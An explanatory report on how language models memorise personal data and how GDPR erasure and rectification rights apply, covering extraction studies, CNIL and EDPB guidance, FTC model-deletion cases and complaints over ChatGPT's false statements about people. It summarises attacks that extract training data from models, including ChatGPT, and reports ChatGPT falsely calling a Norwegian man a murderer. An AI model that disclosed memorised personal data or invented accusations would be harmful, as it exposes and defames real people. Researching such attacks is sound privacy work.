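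The controls make chance an implausible explanation. The researchers also tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after Meta had collected its training data. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage reached their 0.1% threshold for the probability of being generated. In one novel, even the most probable passage had only about a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated.

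Half the books were a random sample, and the researchers chose the rest, including bestsellers they expected models to have memorised. The study therefore does not show how common such cases are. It also cannot be used to estimate how often models memorise personal data, because an address on one obscure page has little in common with a novel quoted across the web.

### Tests on personal data

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested whether Pythia models had memorised personal data. They selected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data and gave the models the text that preceded each one. The model with 6.9 billion parameters completed 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, completed 2.7%. More training also increased the rate. The researchers picked the items by hand, so 13.6% is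 not the risk for an average person, but the result shows that even a very small model can memorise contact details.

Further training on a company's own data brings separate risks. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) measured how much personal data testers could extract in seven languages and found clear differences between the languages, even among models with the same training data. An English test may therefore be a poor guide to what a chatbot discloses in German or Polish. The amount extracted also differed between model architectures.

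### How much fits into the weights

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measure memorisation in bits. A text takes fewer bits to store when a model predicts it well, because a token with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits. They separate memorisation from general knowledge by comparing the model with a reference model.

Suppose a reference model that was not trained on Anna Keller's data gives "Graz" a probability of 3% after "Anna Keller lives in". Storing the word using that model takes about 5.1 bits. If the tested model gives "Graz" a probability of 90%, storing it takes about 0.15 bits, so the tested model has memorised about 4.9 bits about her home town. If the probability is only 4%, the tested model has memorised about 0.4 bits. This measure can therefore show how much a model has retained, while an extraction test gives only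 a yes or a no.

To find the upper limit on memorisation, Morris and colleagues trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences contain no general patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The amount memorised stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At this rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 3.6 gigabytes. The researchers estimate that one such model was trained on about 7 terabytes of data, of which it could memorise roughly 0.05%.

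That rules out storing the whole training set but still leaves a lot of room for personal data. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so 3.6 gigabytes could in principle hold more than 800 million of them, though not the owners' names. In practice, the weights must also store everything else the model has learned.

Estimates of how much a model can memorise vary, and some are well below 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to another family of models and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on artificial facts.

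Morris and colleagues' experiments on real text support part of Hamburg's argument. When they removed all duplicates and used a large enough training set, the model could be made to complete passages from that set no more often than passages not in its training data. The remaining successes came from general knowledge of language. But real training data contain many duplicates, and the result concerns average passages, so a model may still have memorised an unusual one.

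### How well membership inference works

The strongest membership tests work much like the comparison in the EDPB's draft guidelines, but use many more models. To test whether a model was trained on Anna Keller's page, a tester trains many reference models, about half with the page and half without it. The tester then measures how well each predicts the page and checks which group that model resembles.

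Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to find out how well such attacks work. They measured success by the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect attack would give 1. When they trained the models in the usual way, with a single pass through the data, the result stayed below 0.7 for every size and was 0.553 for the largest model. The attacks were more successful after repeated passes, with a result of 0.797 for one model after ten.

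Results for individual texts were unstable. Changing the order of a model's training data could change whether the test classified a text as included. Of the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not. An authority that relied on such a test for a single complaint could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

The researchers also could not practically extract any of the 713 texts that the test had correctly identified. The easiest to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A positive membership test therefore does not show that anyone can obtain the text from the model. Conversely, a model may reproduce a phone number that appears on many pages even if nobody can tell whether a particular page was in its training data.

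Most testers can't afford to train reference models. Simpler tests only check whether the model predicts a text unusually well. According to Morris and colleagues, these tests do no better than chance on an average text if the training set has at least 100 tokens per parameter, which they say is true of all contemporary language models.

### Why the training data do not give the answer

A developer can search the training data for Anna Keller's name, but this does not show what the model has retained. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that any assessment must examine the model itself. The model may have failed to memorise a record because its capacity is limited or because the order of training is random, and it may produce information that was never in the data.

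Memorisation of books varies between models and between books. Llama 3.1 70B and Pythia 12B were both trained on Books3, but only the Llama model memorised most of the Harry Potter book. But that model memorised almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Books3.

*Hubble* (2025) describes a set of models for studying memorisation under controlled conditions. The eight main models have either 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on either 100 or 500 billion tokens. The training data for half of them included specially inserted texts, so researchers can compare how models of different sizes retain the same text and how the amount of other data affects retention.

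Memorisation of a record can change after a model has processed it. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) trained models on text containing Enron email addresses, each of which occurred exactly once. Some addresses became extractable only later, after the models had trained on similar ones. For 177 of these, the researchers removed later text with overlapping names and repeated that part of the training, after which only 10 were still extractable. A test today could therefore fail to extract an address like Anna Keller's, yet the same test could succeed after the developer trains the model on other people called Anna.

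### Removing one person's data can expose another's

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found that when the most exposed images were removed from an image classifier's training data, others became exposed in their place. They ranked 50,000 training images by how easily a membership test could identify them, removed the top 5,000 and trained new models on the rest.

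Before the researchers removed the 5,000 most exposed images, a test that wrongly classified only one in 10,000 outside images as training data correctly identified 1.5% of the training images. It identified 0.1% of the other 45,000, so the researchers expected the same rate after retraining the model on those images alone. The rate was instead 0.6%, because images that had been safe were now unusual compared with the rest and therefore easier to identify. Removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect on the rate, so the smaller training set was not the cause.

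Borkar and colleagues found the same effect for email addresses in a language model. They extracted as many addresses as they could with 25,000 prompts, deleted those addresses from the data and repeated the fine-tuning. The same prompts then produced addresses that had not appeared before. New addresses stopped appearing after four rounds. To rule out random differences between training runs, they also trained five new models on the unchanged data, and these revealed fewer addresses. Unlike in the image study, removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed others.

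Adding training data can also make the existing data easier to extract. When the researchers trained a model on all the addresses instead of a tenth of them, they extracted over seven times as many addresses from that same tenth.

These experiments show that a developer who removes Anna Keller's data can't assume that everyone else's risk stays the same. The developer would have to test the new model for other people's data as well as hers. The experiments used fairly small models and one kind of personal data, so they don't show that erasure usually makes other people worse off.

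### What outsiders can find out about closed models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) also recovered training data from a commercial product, ChatGPT. They concluded in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that the training meant to make chatbots behave properly does not eliminate memorisation. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes attempts, not all successful, to recover books from four commercial models.

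Such studies can prove that a closed model has memorised particular texts, but they can't establish how much it has memorised overall. Outsiders usually don't have its training data, so they can't draw a random sample of records to test. If the service returns only text, they also can't calculate how likely the model is to produce a passage and have to generate thousands of replies instead.

A failed extraction is even harder to interpret. The model may not have memorised the text, the prompt may have been wrong, or an output filter may have blocked the reply. A correct answer can be ambiguous too, because the chatbot may have found it through web search or guessed it.

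Measurements of open models do not show how much a larger commercial model memorises. The book study tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the study of strong membership tests used models with only up to about 1 billion. A larger commercial model might memorise more, but its developer may have removed duplicates and personal data before training, which could reduce memorisation. Nobody can say which effect is greater without access to the model and its training data.

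The developer can run much better tests. For example, it can add invented records, known as canaries, to the training data and later try to extract them. But Graßhoff and colleagues point out that a company using someone else's model can't do this, and that knowing a model's general tendency to leak data may not be enough to answer an individual's request. If the developer extracts 2 of 1,000 canaries, Anna Keller still doesn't know whether the model has memorised her address.

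## Erasure requests and orders to delete a model

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can require a developer to erase their data from a training dataset, and from a model if its weights contain the data. Legal scholars and the French authority disagree about whether such a request can oblige the developer to retrain the model. Authorities can order a company to delete an entire model, but neither a request nor an order reliably removes copies that others have downloaded.

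### Grounds for erasure

The right to erasure goes back to a 2014 ruling on search engines. The EU's Court of Justice allowed people to ask for the removal of outdated or irrelevant results for their name, as *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) recounts, and Article 17 later turned this into a general right. It can apply even to accurate and current data, but the person needs one of six grounds:

| Ground | Example involving a model |
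|---|---|
| The controller no longer needs the data | A developer keeps scraped pages after it has stopped training on them |
| The person withdraws consent, and no other legal basis applies | An actor who agreed to the use of her voice changes her mind |
| The person objects, and the controller has no overriding grounds | A man objects to training on posts he wrote as a teenager |
| The processing was unlawful | A developer trained on patient records, and no exception for health data applied |
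| The law requires erasure | A national law sets a date by which the developer must delete the data |
| An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent | A games company trained a chatbot on children's messages |

Objection is usually the most practical ground for erasing text taken from the web, because developers mostly rely on legitimate interest. *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), a draft by the French authority CNIL, gives examples of personal reasons for objecting, such as compromising photographs and statements made online as a minor. According to the draft, the balance between such reasons and the developer's compelling grounds depends particularly on how likely the model is to disclose the data and how sensitive the data are.

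Anyone can request erasure on the ground that their data were processed unlawfully, but this depends on whether the developer had a legal basis for training, which the cases against OpenAI, Meta and X have left open. Some cases are simpler. For example, if a woman points out that a dataset contains her health data and no exception applies, she can require the developer to delete them without any ruling on the rest of the dataset.

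### Freedom of expression and other exceptions

Article 17 does not apply where processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, or legal claims. It also exempts archiving, research and statistics, but only if erasure would make their purpose impossible to achieve or seriously impair it. A developer that calls its training scientific research would struggle to show this for one person's data, since a model trained without that data would work just as well.

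The exception for freedom of expression matters most for public figures. *The Right to Be Remembered* (2025) argues that removing accurate data from models conflicts with society's interest in a complete historical record, and compares the removal to a lobotomy. The argument is convincing for a minister's conduct in office but weaker for a private person. A model is also a poor archive, because it mixes retained information with invented details. Newspapers and libraries can keep the original documents even if a developer removes them from its training data.

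### Finding the person in the model

A developer can erase someone's data only if it can find that data. Article 11 does not require a controller to keep or collect extra information solely to identify people. If the controller can show that it cannot identify someone, the rights to access, rectification and erasure do not apply unless the person supplies information that lets the controller identify them. Article 12(2) lets a controller refuse a request only if it shows that it cannot identify the person.

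CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), the final version of the French guidance, describes how this could work for a language model:

1. The person supplies details that help to find the data, such as a username, the address of a web page or a photograph. The developer may ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts.
2. If the developer still has the training data, it looks for the person there.
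3. The developer enters a set of carefully chosen prompts to check whether the model has retained anything about them. It can also ask the person for prompts that reveal their data, such as the beginning of an article.
4. The developer reports what it found, with examples of replies that contain the person's data. If it can neither confirm nor rule out memorisation, it says so.

The developer also has to check where a reply came from. A chatbot may have found Anna Keller's address through web search or in a database connected to the model. Changing the weights would not help in that case, and she would need to contact whoever controls that source.

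According to the guidance, developers generally cannot currently find everything a model has memorised about a person unless that person provides more information. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of this could become a "dangerous loophole", because almost any developer could claim to be unable to identify anyone. They also see a legal difficulty with the obvious remedy of making developers test their models more thoroughly. Such tests may amount to collecting extra information to identify someone, which Article 11 does not require, and an extraction attack can expose other people's data.

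These objections are stronger coming from a company that downloaded a model without its training data than from the original developer, which can search the data and use what it finds to choose prompts. They also become hard to defend once someone submits a prompt that makes the model output their data. But asking people for such prompts favours those who already know what the model has retained, and many others will never find one that works.

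### The dataset, the weights and the outputs

A request can concern data in three places. CNIL recommends that developers tell people which of these a reply covers, because someone told that their data have been "deleted" may wrongly assume that the model has changed.

| Place | What a developer can erase | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training dataset | The passages about the person, or the details that identify them | Copies the search missed, datasets already shared, and everything the model has learned |
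| Weights | The person's influence, by retraining without their data | Older copies of the model |
| Outputs | Stored replies and conversations | Replies that users have saved, and the model's ability to produce the same reply again |

The dataset is the easiest place to erase data, but a developer still has to find the right passages among billions of pages. With an index of web addresses, it could directly find any page that a person names. In its 2024 draft guidance, CNIL told developers who scrape the web to keep the address of every page. In the final version, it recommends such an index as one possible solution and says the GDPR does not require it. Making the index optional reduces the work of documenting training but may leave a person with no practical way to locate their data.

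Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* lists anonymisation and delisting, as well as destruction, as possible forms of erasure. It says it is debatable whether approximate removal from a model would satisfy laws that require complete and permanent erasure. In a dataset, replacing Anna Keller's name may be enough if nobody can identify her from the rest of the passage, but it won't be if the passage also names her café and her village.

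Deleting the training text does not fully erase personal data that the model has memorised. In *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, an expert report for the EDPB, Shrishak (2025) concludes that a developer must remove both the data and their influence on the trained model. An output filter can stop a chatbot from repeating the data, but it leaves them in the weights.

### Can Article 17 require retraining?

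The most reliable way to remove someone's influence on a model is to discard the model, delete their data from the dataset and retrain on the rest. Shrishak considers this effective, and practical for small models, but notes that it is very expensive for large ones and requires the developer to have kept the dataset. Some methods retrain only part of a model, but developers have to build them into the original training.

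*Algorithms that forget* (Juliussen, Rui and Johansen, 2023) argues, in a passage quoted by Graßhoff and colleagues, that full retraining is the only current method with a theoretically proven guarantee of erasure. It concludes that "the request for full model retraining has a legal basis in Art. 17". On this strict view, a developer who is legally required to erase personal data from a model has to retrain it in full.

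The wording of the GDPR supports them. Article 17(1) requires erasure "without undue delay" and has no exception for cost, although the legislators evidently knew how to limit a duty because of its cost. Article 17(2), on data that a controller has made public, expressly takes the cost of implementation into account, and Article 19 excuses a controller from notifying recipients if this would take disproportionate effort.

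CNIL takes a more flexible view. It weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could cause against the developer's freedom to conduct a business, taking into account the money and computing power needed for retraining and its environmental impact. In one of its examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase their data from a large language model. The model was trained on many public sources and gives users proper information about the roles of certain public figures. The developer may in principle refuse because retraining would be very expensive.

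Cost alone does not always justify refusing a request. In another CNIL example, an insurance model trained on real cases reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. Where retraining is disproportionate, CNIL recommends other measures, such as output filters that users cannot circumvent. Graßhoff and colleagues quote the refusal in the earlier example without mentioning that it concerns a public figure, which makes the French position look more favourable to developers than it is.

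CNIL's position became more favourable to developers between the draft and the final text. The draft told them to consider retraining whenever it was not disproportionate. The final text added the example of a justified refusal and filters as an alternative to retraining. CNIL also warns that developers may later have to grant requests they can now refuse, if techniques for identifying or removing data improve.

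The legal basis for weighing costs depends on why someone is entitled to erasure. When a person objects under Article 21, their interests are weighed against the developer's, and the developer could argue that the expense of retraining is one of its compelling grounds. Article 17 provides for no such balancing when the developer processed the data unlawfully, so the developer would have to rely on the general principle in the GDPR's preamble that data protection is not absolute. The French approach is therefore easier to defend for lawful training than for unlawful training, where it would let a company benefit from having made the data expensive to remove.

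### One article on 400 websites

Suppose a local newspaper reported ten years ago that Anna Keller's café had failed and left her with €80,000 in personal debts. Four hundred websites copied the article, and a chatbot developer scraped all of them. Without using web search, the chatbot now mentions the debts when someone asks about her. She has repaid the debts, and she objects because customers of her new business keep bringing them up.

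She sends the developer the article and the prompt. Together they make it possible to find her, so the developer can hardly rely on Article 11. The newspaper may be able to keep the article online because of freedom of expression, but a developer has a weaker claim to that exception for a private person's old debts. Unless the developer has other compelling grounds, it must delete the article from its dataset.

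Searching for the text will find exact copies but may miss translations and shortened versions. If the developer finds and deletes 90% of the 400 copies, 40 remain. Memorisation grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 400 to 40 reduces the average risk only about as much as going from 40 to 4. A new model trained on the cleaned dataset could therefore still disclose her debts. The article also remains on the 400 websites, so the developer has to keep some record of it to exclude it from future scraping.

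On the strict view, the developer must also retrain. It can combine requests, as CNIL suggests, but the deadline limits how long it can wait. The developer normally has one month, or three if the requests are numerous or complex. Suppose training takes two months and costs €50 million. To finish within three months of every request, the developer would have to start a new run each month:

12 runs × €50 million = €600 million a year.

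With 1,000 valid requests a year, that is €600,000 per request. For a small insurance model that costs €5,000 to retrain, the same schedule would cost €60,000 a year, or €60 per request. The two views therefore lead to different results mainly for large models.

The French guidance would probably not allow the developer to reject Anna Keller's request outright. She is not a public figure, and her debts resemble the insurance settlement more than a politician's official duties. The developer would probably delete the copies it can find, filter the chatbot's replies and leave the article out when it next trains a model. Her data would stay in the current weights until then.

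A temporary filter is a workable compromise if the developer soon trains a new model and stops using the old one. Without a replacement date, the filter could become permanent. The strict view follows the text of Article 17 more closely, but applying it to every successful request could make a large model impossible to operate. Neither the article by Juliussen and colleagues nor the French guidance binds a court.

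### Orders by an authority

An authority can order erasure even if nobody has complained, as the EDPB noted in its 2024 opinion, citing a Court of Justice ruling from March of that year. If a company trained a model unlawfully, the authority can order it to erase the part of the dataset that it used unlawfully or, if partial erasure is not possible, the whole dataset, the model, or both.

An order to delete a model must be proportionate. The factors the EDPB lists include the risks to people, the gravity of the infringement, the amount of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. An authority can also consider whether the company could remedy the infringement by other means, such as retraining.

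Suppose a developer unlawfully scraped a private health forum, and the posts make up 0.01% of its training data. If the posts are in a separate folder, the authority can order the developer to delete them and then consider whether the model has retained any of them. If the developer mixed all its sources and kept no record, it can't isolate the posts, which strengthens the case for a wider order. Good records may therefore protect a developer from a wider order, even though the GDPR does not always require it to keep the address of every page.

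Deleting only the dataset would punish the developer but might not help the forum's members, because the model's weights would remain. It would also prevent the developer from training a replacement that excludes the posts. An authority that wants such a replacement would do better to order the developer to remove the posts from the dataset and retrain before deleting the remaining data.

### What unlawful training means for later use

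The Irish authority had asked the EDPB whether unlawful training also makes later use of the model unlawful. The EDPB distinguished three scenarios:

1. **The same company trains and uses a model that contains personal data.** An order to delete unlawfully processed data also prevents the company from using them later. Without such an order, the authority decides case by case whether the lack of a legal basis for training affects the model's use. If the company relies on legitimate interest for that use, the unlawful training counts in the balancing test, for example because people could not expect it.
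2. **Another company uses a model that contains personal data.** The authority examines both companies. The second must have made an appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully, considering where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found an infringement. The greater the risk to people, the more thorough the check has to be.
3. **The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it.** If using the model demonstrably involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use, and the unlawful training does not affect it. The law applies again to any personal data that users type in.

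The second scenario matters to businesses that build on someone else's model. If a court has published a ruling that a developer trained its model on stolen customer files, a bank that later licenses the model can't claim it didn't know. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must declare that the system complies with data protection law. An authority can take that declaration into account, but it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

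In the third scenario, a developer could benefit from breaking the law, since it may keep a valuable model as long as no personal data remain in it. Authorities can still act against the original training, including by imposing a fine. It is less clear whether they could order the model's deletion. The EDPB refers to the same corrective measures as in the other scenarios, but a power to erase personal data is an awkward basis for deleting a model that contains none. The developer would first have to prove that the model is anonymous, and the EDPB does not accept the developer's word alone.

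### European practice and American settlements

No authority ordered the deletion of a generative model in the best-known European cases. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI and ordered it to run an information campaign. In Ireland, X undertook not to train further on certain posts, and Meta changed its safeguards before training. Authorities had opportunities to order deletion against major developers and chose other measures, though these cases do not rule out a deletion order against a less prominent company.

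In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required a company to delete models as part of a settlement. In its 2021 case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, the FTC alleged that the company had switched on face recognition automatically for most users and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, Everalbum used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses under another name.

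Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, as well as the models and algorithms it had developed with users' uploads. Rohit Chopra, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, called this an "important course correction" from earlier settlements. The company also had to report on its compliance after a year, and the commission agreed to publish the report after an advocacy group asked for it, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

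A 2026 case also led to the deletion of models, but less directly. In March the commission filed a proposed settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match, which it accused of sharing users' data despite their privacy promises (Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026)). The face recognition company Clarifai had received about three million photos from OkCupid in 2014. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai has deleted the photos and the models it trained on them.

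Clarifai certified to the commission on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, which it had held for twelve years. It told a member of Congress on 16 April that it had deleted the models, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). The commission had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and the reported terms of the settlement bind OkCupid and Match. The case is therefore better evidence that pressure can lead companies to delete models than that regulators will order them to.

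The American cases rest on broken promises to consumers, whereas a European authority can act on any unlawful processing, even if the company made no promises. Deleting a whole model avoids having to find one person's data in it. Deletion was a reasonable remedy for face recognition models built from improperly obtained photos. Under the EDPB's criteria, a similar model in Europe would also be a strong candidate for deletion, because face data are sensitive and the unlawful data make up much of its training data. Deletion would be much harder to justify for a general-purpose language model if the unlawful data made up a tiny share of its training set.

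### Copies and derived models

Even a successful erasure changes only the copies that someone updates. Graßhoff and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- **The developer offers the model only as an online service.** It can replace the model on its own servers, and every user then gets the new version.
- **The developer supplies the model to particular companies.** Article 19 requires it to notify each recipient of an erasure or correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.
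- **The developer publishes the weights.** Article 17(2) requires reasonable steps to inform other controllers that the person has requested erasure, taking account of technology and cost. The GDPR has no comparable duty for corrections to published data.

For models supplied to particular companies, CNIL expects the developer to provide an updated version and, if necessary, to require customers by contract to use it. A developer with a list of customers can do this, though frequent updates to many customers involve a lot of data, since a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Developers of open-weight models rarely have such a list. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had been downloaded over a billion times. Some of those downloads were repeats, but Meta could not contact everyone who had made them.

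Many recipients also change a model before they use it. Suppose a developer publishes a model that contains information about Anna Keller's debts. A software company fine-tunes it to answer customers' questions, and a bank adapts the software company's version for its own chatbot. If she complains to the bank and it removes the information from its model, the other two models still contain it. If she complains to the original developer instead, and it corrects its own model, the bank's model stays the same.

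If the software company installed the corrected weights, it would lose its own fine-tuning and have to repeat that work on the corrected model. The bank would then have to redo its fine-tuning on the software company's new model. A developer that keeps training one model on new data has a similar problem, since each version starts from the weights of the one before.

Graßhoff and colleagues call such derived models "models in the dark". Companies usually know their direct suppliers and customers but not those further along the chain, and a member of the public may not know that the chain exists. With each derived model, another organisation holds a copy of the data. The GDPR may not cover someone who runs a downloaded model at home for purely personal purposes.

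Developers could build in automatic updates, as software companies do, but a user who has the weights can run the model without the update mechanism. Updates can also create a privacy risk, because anyone who has both the old and the corrected model can compare them to find out what the developer removed. Researchers have reconstructed deleted training data from some models in this way. With open weights, the old version stays available for the comparison.

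Notification under Article 19 works reasonably well for a short chain of known customers. For a popular open-weight model, the developer can publish a notice and a corrected version, but most existing copies may remain unchanged. Preventing the model from memorising the data before release protects people far better than any later notification.

### Objecting before training

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, published for consultation in July 2026, acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current technology. It treats this difficulty as one of the consequences for individuals that count against a developer in the balancing test. The French guidance treats the same difficulty as a possible reason to refuse a request. The difficulty could therefore help a developer after training but make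 the training itself harder to justify.

A developer can improve its position in the balancing test by offering people a right to object before it collects their data, without requiring a reason. It can also keep an opt-out list, where people identify themselves on particular websites so that the developer does not collect their data there. The EDPB considers it good practice to publish a searchable list of the addresses of scraped pages, with the dates of collection. Its 2024 opinion also suggested that developers could grant erasure even when none of the grounds in Article 17 applies, and let people report how they made a model reproduce their data so that the developer can repeat the steps.

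The draft is stricter about special category data that a developer collects by accident. It draws on a Court of Justice ruling about search engines to suggest that the prohibition on processing such data may apply only within the developer's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". To rely on this limit, the developer must have tried to avoid collecting the data and must delete them from its datasets as soon as it identifies them. Someone who asks for deletion need only give a plausible indication that the data are sensitive.

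If the model still reveals such data, the developer must act immediately, for example by strengthening its output filter. In the longer term, it should consider removing the data from the model itself. The EDPB would accept machine unlearning as an alternative to filters or retraining if the technique can one day guarantee deletion. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, according to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026). The final guidelines may differ.

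An opt-out list would work best for someone's own social media profile, which they can easily identify. It would help Anna Keller much less with the article about her café. She would have to know in advance which developers were scraping the web, and then find 400 pages that other people had published. A developer could make this easier by accepting the text of the article once and excluding every copy it recognises. She would still have to repeat the request to every other developer.

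## Correcting or blocking what a model says about a person

The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to correct errors on request. OpenAI has told people in Poland and Austria that it cannot correct a false statement ChatGPT makes about them, but can stop the chatbot from mentioning them. Authorities in three countries have received complaints about false statements since 2023, but none is known to have ruled on whether blocking is enough.

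### Accuracy and rectification

Under Article 5(1)(d), a controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay, even if nobody complains. Whether data is accurate depends on what the controller uses it for. A customer's address from 2019 is accurate in a record of that year's deliveries, but inaccurate in a current mailing list if the customer has moved.

Under the right to rectification in Article 16, people can demand a correction or add a statement to incomplete data. If someone disputes data about them, Article 18 lets them demand that the controller restrict its use of the data while it checks them.

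In a customer database, a company can correct Anna Keller's birth year by overwriting 1979 with 1984. A language model has no such record to overwrite, and it may output "1979" even though no page in its training data contains that year for her. For example, after "Anna Keller was born in", the model might assign a probability of 8% to 1979, 7% to 1981 and 6% to 1984, the correct year, with the rest spread over other years.

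Preventing the model from producing "1979" would not correct the answer. The remaining probabilities would rise by a factor of 1/0.92, which brings the correct year, 1984, to only about 6.5%. If the software always picks the most probable year, it will output 1981. If it picks a year at random according to these probabilities, it will be wrong more than 93% of the time.

To correct the answer, the developer has to make 1984 much more probable or train the model to output "I don't know". The first option adds a fact about Anna Keller that the model did not reliably hold before. Rectification can therefore conflict with erasure, and someone who wants a chatbot to hold less information about them may prefer that it give no answer.

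### Olejnik's complaint in Poland

The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik asked ChatGPT for his biography. It gave the wrong title and year for one of his papers and credited him with several articles he had not written. According to his lawyer, Gawronski (2023), in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*, Olejnik asked OpenAI on 27 March 2023 to correct the passage about the paper and tell him what data it had about him.

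OpenAI first replied that it had dealt with the request by blocking ChatGPT from answering questions that contained his name. In April it wrote that it was "unable to change the information" but could prevent ChatGPT from generating his name if he wished. It explained that ChatGPT predicts the most likely next word, which is not always the most accurate, and that it warns users about errors. For a researcher, a block on his name is a poor substitute for a correction, because it also hides the papers he did write.

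Olejnik complained to the Polish authority, UODO, in August 2023. He asked it to make OpenAI give him access to his personal data, correct that data, and submit its data protection impact assessment for ChatGPT. UODO confirmed in *The technology has to be compliant with the GDPR* (2023) that it was handling the case and would question OpenAI.

Olejnik did not go to the Irish authority, partly because of a 2019 French decision against Google. The French authority had found that the one-stop shop did not apply, because Google's Irish office had no power to decide how the company processed the data.

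In May 2025, the president of the Polish data protection authority expected a decision on ChatGPT within weeks, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks* (Newman, 2025). The authority had not published one by March 2026.

### noyb's complaints in Austria and Norway

In April 2024 noyb, a Vienna-based organisation that brings data protection cases, complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for him. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed in Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) that he was the public figure.

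OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date. It could filter replies to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024). OpenAI also did not disclose what data about him it was processing or where the data came from. noyb asked the authority to investigate how OpenAI ensures accuracy, to order the company to answer his access request and comply with the GDPR, and to fine it.

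The Austrian authority tried to settle the case. In June OpenAI replied to Schrems's access request, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. The authority then concluded that Austria was not solely responsible for the case, which reached the complaint-handling unit of Ireland's DPC in January 2025. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed the case as pending in late 2025.

The Norwegian case is much more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private person from Trondheim, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. According to the *Complaint* (2025) that noyb filed with the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025, he complained to OpenAI and got a template answer.

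The false story included the man's real home town, Trondheim, and the correct number and sex of his children. It also got the age gap between two of them roughly right. BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* says this suggests that ChatGPT had some accurate information about him. It may have, but a model could also guess Trondheim from a Norwegian name, because the city is one of Norway's largest. To find out whether the model guessed or had retained data about him, OpenAI would have to compare it with one trained without any text about him.

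noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune its model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also suggested a fine and requested a temporary limit on the use of his data during the investigation. In public, OpenAI answered that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models.

Norway applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU. To keep the case in Norway, noyb complained only against OpenAI's American company and argued that the Irish subsidiary, whose staff worked mostly in sales, did not control the model. This did not work, and by the end of June 2025 Ireland's DPC was the lead authority. In November 2026, noyb still listed the complaint as pending.

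### Is a disclaimer enough?

OpenAI's letter to Olejnik contains the elements of a defence against all three complaints. A language model predicts likely words and does not look up facts. Under Article 5(1)(d), accuracy depends on the purpose of the processing, and one could argue that the purpose here is to produce plausible text. OpenAI tells users that replies may be wrong, so they should not read a reply as a factual claim about anyone.

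Other kinds of prediction give this argument some support. If a bank estimates that an applicant has a 20% chance of defaulting, the estimate does not become inaccurate when she repays the loan. But the bank presents its estimate as a probability, whereas ChatGPT stated Holmen's conviction and sentence as fact. Nothing in the reply distinguished the invented murders from his real home town.

In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb's lawyers argue that a company cannot escape a legal duty by announcing that it does not comply with it. Holmen feared that people would think "there is no smoke without fire". A general warning does little to prevent this, because it does not tell readers which statements are false. noyb had earlier cited a New York Times report that chatbots invent information at least 3% of the time.

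The EDPB's taskforce on ChatGPT also concluded in 2024 that warnings help prevent misunderstandings but are not enough to comply with the accuracy principle. The argument that ChatGPT is only meant to produce plausible text is weak as well, because people use it to find out about other people and OpenAI has added web search for such questions.

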